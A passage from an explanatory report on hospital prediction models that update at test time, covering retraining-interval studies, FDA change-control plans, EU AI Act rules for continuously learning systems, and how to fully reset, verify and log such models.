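| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

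Without retraining, the AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while the bed error almost quadrupled, from 2.7 to 10.6. The model increasingly predicted too few admissions. Retraining every three years gave the same average AUC as weekly retraining but more than twice the bed error. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have seen no reason to retrain more often than every three years.

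Williams and colleagues call monthly retraining non-inferior to weekly retraining. Their test only failed to find a significant difference, which is weaker evidence than non-inferiority requires, but the two averages are close and monthly retraining takes a quarter of the computation. Results at longer intervals don't follow a smooth trend, perhaps because they depended on whether a retraining date fell before or after the COVID-19 wave of early 2022.

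The bed errors also look too small to be errors for single days. With about 187 visits a day and the study's Brier score of 0.113, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically miss by about 3.7 beds if the children's outcomes were independent. The published figures may average several days together, but they can still show which intervals work better.

A second simulation used data from a general hospital in the same region. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from the next six years. The unchanged model had an average AUC of 0.875 and a bed error of 7.42. Retraining every six months gave an AUC of 0.893 and a bed error of 4.02, and retraining every three months gave 0.892 and 4.48. The difference between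 the two schedules was not significant. The abstract swaps the bed errors for these two schedules.

These bed errors can't be compared with those from the children's hospital. The second model's error on its training data was only 0.035 beds a day, which is possible only if days when it predicted too many admissions cancel out days when it predicted too few.

Retraining slowed the decline at the general hospital, but the bed error still rose over the six years, while the AUC of the retrained models improved. Each retraining used all earlier data, so recent changes had little influence on the new version. The researchers suggest testing shorter training windows.

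Neither simulation included test-time training, but both show a limit of resetting the weights after each patient, which is that every patient still starts from source weights that are getting older. At the children's hospital, the relationship between admission and inputs such as the urgency rating had also changed, and such a shift can barely be detected from unlabelled readings. A hospital would therefore need to retrain with labels from time to time, whether or not it resets the weights after each patient. If it does reset them, each retrained version would become the new source model.

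### Testing an update before patients depend on it

Retraining on labelled data produces a new version that the hospital can test on other patients before anyone uses it. A test-time update affects a prediction seconds later, before anyone knows the patient's outcome, so nobody can check whether that update helped.

If the weights are reset after each patient, the hospital can test the whole procedure in advance. It can adapt the source model separately to each of several thousand past patients and compare the predictions with the outcomes. Future patients will go through the same procedure. If updates carry over from one patient to the next, a test on past patients covers only the weights the model reached on that sequence of patients, and the live model will soon have different weights.

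A hospital could also let updates accumulate in a copy of the model that nobody uses for predictions. Every month, it could test the copy on patients with known outcomes and release it only if it did better than the current version. Accumulating updates this way would be a form of ordinary retraining, since the hospital could likewise reject a bad version before using it.

### The US rules

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally get new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with the device and, once the FDA approves it, can make those changes without a new application.

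The FDA published guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 version explains these parts in detail. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan can break the law, and the FDA can have the device seized.

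One of the FDA's invented examples is an intensive-care monitor that warns of sudden deterioration. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original's. If the retrained version passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it. In a variation, the retrained model can also predict deterioration before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan did not include it.

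The 2024 text covers automatic software changes, including "continuous learning", and changes that differ between hospitals or individual patients. It recommends that manufacturers set clear limits on automatic updates and discuss them with the FDA early.

A model that resets after each patient could fit these rules in two ways. The FDA might regard the temporary update as part of how the authorised device calculates a score. The device would then be the same before and after every patient, and the update would not need a change plan. Or the FDA might treat each adapted copy as an automatic change for one patient. The manufacturer could then describe the limits on these changes in its change plan, such as five steps of a fixed size from one approved set of weights. The first interpretation seems more natural, but a manufacturer would want to confirm it with the FDA before relying on it.

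A model that never resets would clearly count as changing automatically. The FDA will consider plans for such devices, but this model's changes would be hard to describe in a plan because its future weights depend on patients who have not yet arrived. The 2024 text also recommends comparing each modified version with both the original and the previous version on separate test data, and rejecting any version that fails. A 100-patient unit making 2,400 updates a day would have 2,400 versions to test each day.

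Software could run those tests automatically on stored records of patients whose outcomes are known. But if the same records were used thousands of times to choose which version to keep, the model would gradually become tuned to them, and the test would no longer be independent. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. It also asks them to assess the cumulative effect of all planned changes and to say whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version.

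### The EU rules

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider specified and documented them at the first assessment.

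Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This risk is obvious for a model that trains on its own pseudo-labels. Even if a model trains on a reconstruction task instead, its predictions can affect later readings by changing how doctors treat patients.

A model that never resets clearly continues to learn, so its provider would have to define the permitted changes in its weights and performance. There is a good argument that a model that fully resets after each patient does not continue to learn, because it keeps nothing from one patient to the next. The Act does not explicitly settle this, so a cautious provider would document the temporary updates.

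Under the adopted text, the high-risk rules were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, so a manufacturer would need to check which date now applies.

### Restoring more than the weights

Both legal arguments for a resetting model depend on a complete reset, which has to cover everything the software retains from earlier patients.

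| What else to restore | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| The optimiser's memory of past gradients | Earlier patients' gradients push the next patient's weights |
| Running means and variances in normalisation layers | Earlier patients' readings change how the network scales the next patient's |
| Buffers of recent inputs, features or prompts | Earlier patients' data enter the next update |
| Masking probabilities and running averages | Earlier patients affect which values the software hides or how far it adapts |

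The *optimiser* is the part of the software that turns gradients into weight changes. Many optimisers use momentum, which adds most of the previous movement to each new step:

$$v\leftarrow0.9\,v+g,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta v$$

Suppose the software takes five steps per patient, then restores the weights $\theta$ but not the momentum $v$. If both patients' gradients are constant and equally large, then over the second patient's five steps, that patient's own gradients move the weights by $13.1\,\eta g$, and the momentum left over from the first patient moves them by $15.1\,\eta g$. The first patient would therefore influence the adapted weights more than the second, whose risk the model is predicting.

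In the safest design, the software keeps the approved model in read-only storage, makes a fresh copy with a new optimiser for each case, and deletes the copy after the prediction. It never has to undo an update, and the approved model stays intact even if the program crashes halfway through one. Copying takes almost no time for a network as small as Vent.io's.

The hospital should also verify the reset. Before each case, the software can compute a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code that changes if even one bit does, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. But a hash covers only what the programmer included in it. A second test is to score patient A, then a patient B with extreme readings, then A again. With the same random seed, both scores for A should be identical. (Some graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, so the test may need special settings or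 a tiny tolerance.)

If either check fails, the software should withhold the score. Control Tower's team has a similar rule for serious faults, such as a completely missing input, and sends staff a red warning not to use the tool.

### Reproducing a score and keeping patients apart

After a harmful decision, investigators may need to reconstruct the score a doctor saw. For a model that resets its weights, the log needs to include the versions of the approved weights and software, the exact inputs after missing values were filled in, the step size and number of steps, and the random seed. It should also include the source model's score for the same patient, so investigators can see how much the adaptation changed the score.

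If a model keeps its updates, the log also needs to include its weights at that moment. Vent.io's weights take up roughly 170 kilobytes, so saving them after each of 2,400 daily updates would require about 150 gigabytes a year, which is manageable. Doing the same for a model with a billion weights would require almost ten terabytes a day.

The hospital could instead save the weights occasionally and replay the updates in between. At AdaTTT's 0.29 seconds per step, replaying a full year would take about three days. But the hospital would have to keep every patient's inputs in their original order, and investigating one patient's score would involve the records of many others.

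Resetting the weights doesn't stop patients in the same batch from affecting each other's predictions, so the software should process one patient at a time or use fixed normalisation statistics from training. AdaTTT replaces hidden inputs with values from other patients, and these should come from a fixed, approved collection rather than from patients currently in the unit.

If updates carry over within a hospital stay, the software should link each adapted copy of the model to the patient's identity rather than the bed, because patients change beds. It should delete the copy at discharge and start a new one if someone corrects a mistaken identity in the records.

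Deleting a patient's data is much harder when updates carry over between patients, because the patient's readings influence the weights and every later update. To remove that influence exactly, the hospital would have to return to weights saved before the patient arrived and rerun the updates since then using everyone else's data. If the model is fully reset after each patient, the hospital can delete the patient's log and any temporary copy of the model.
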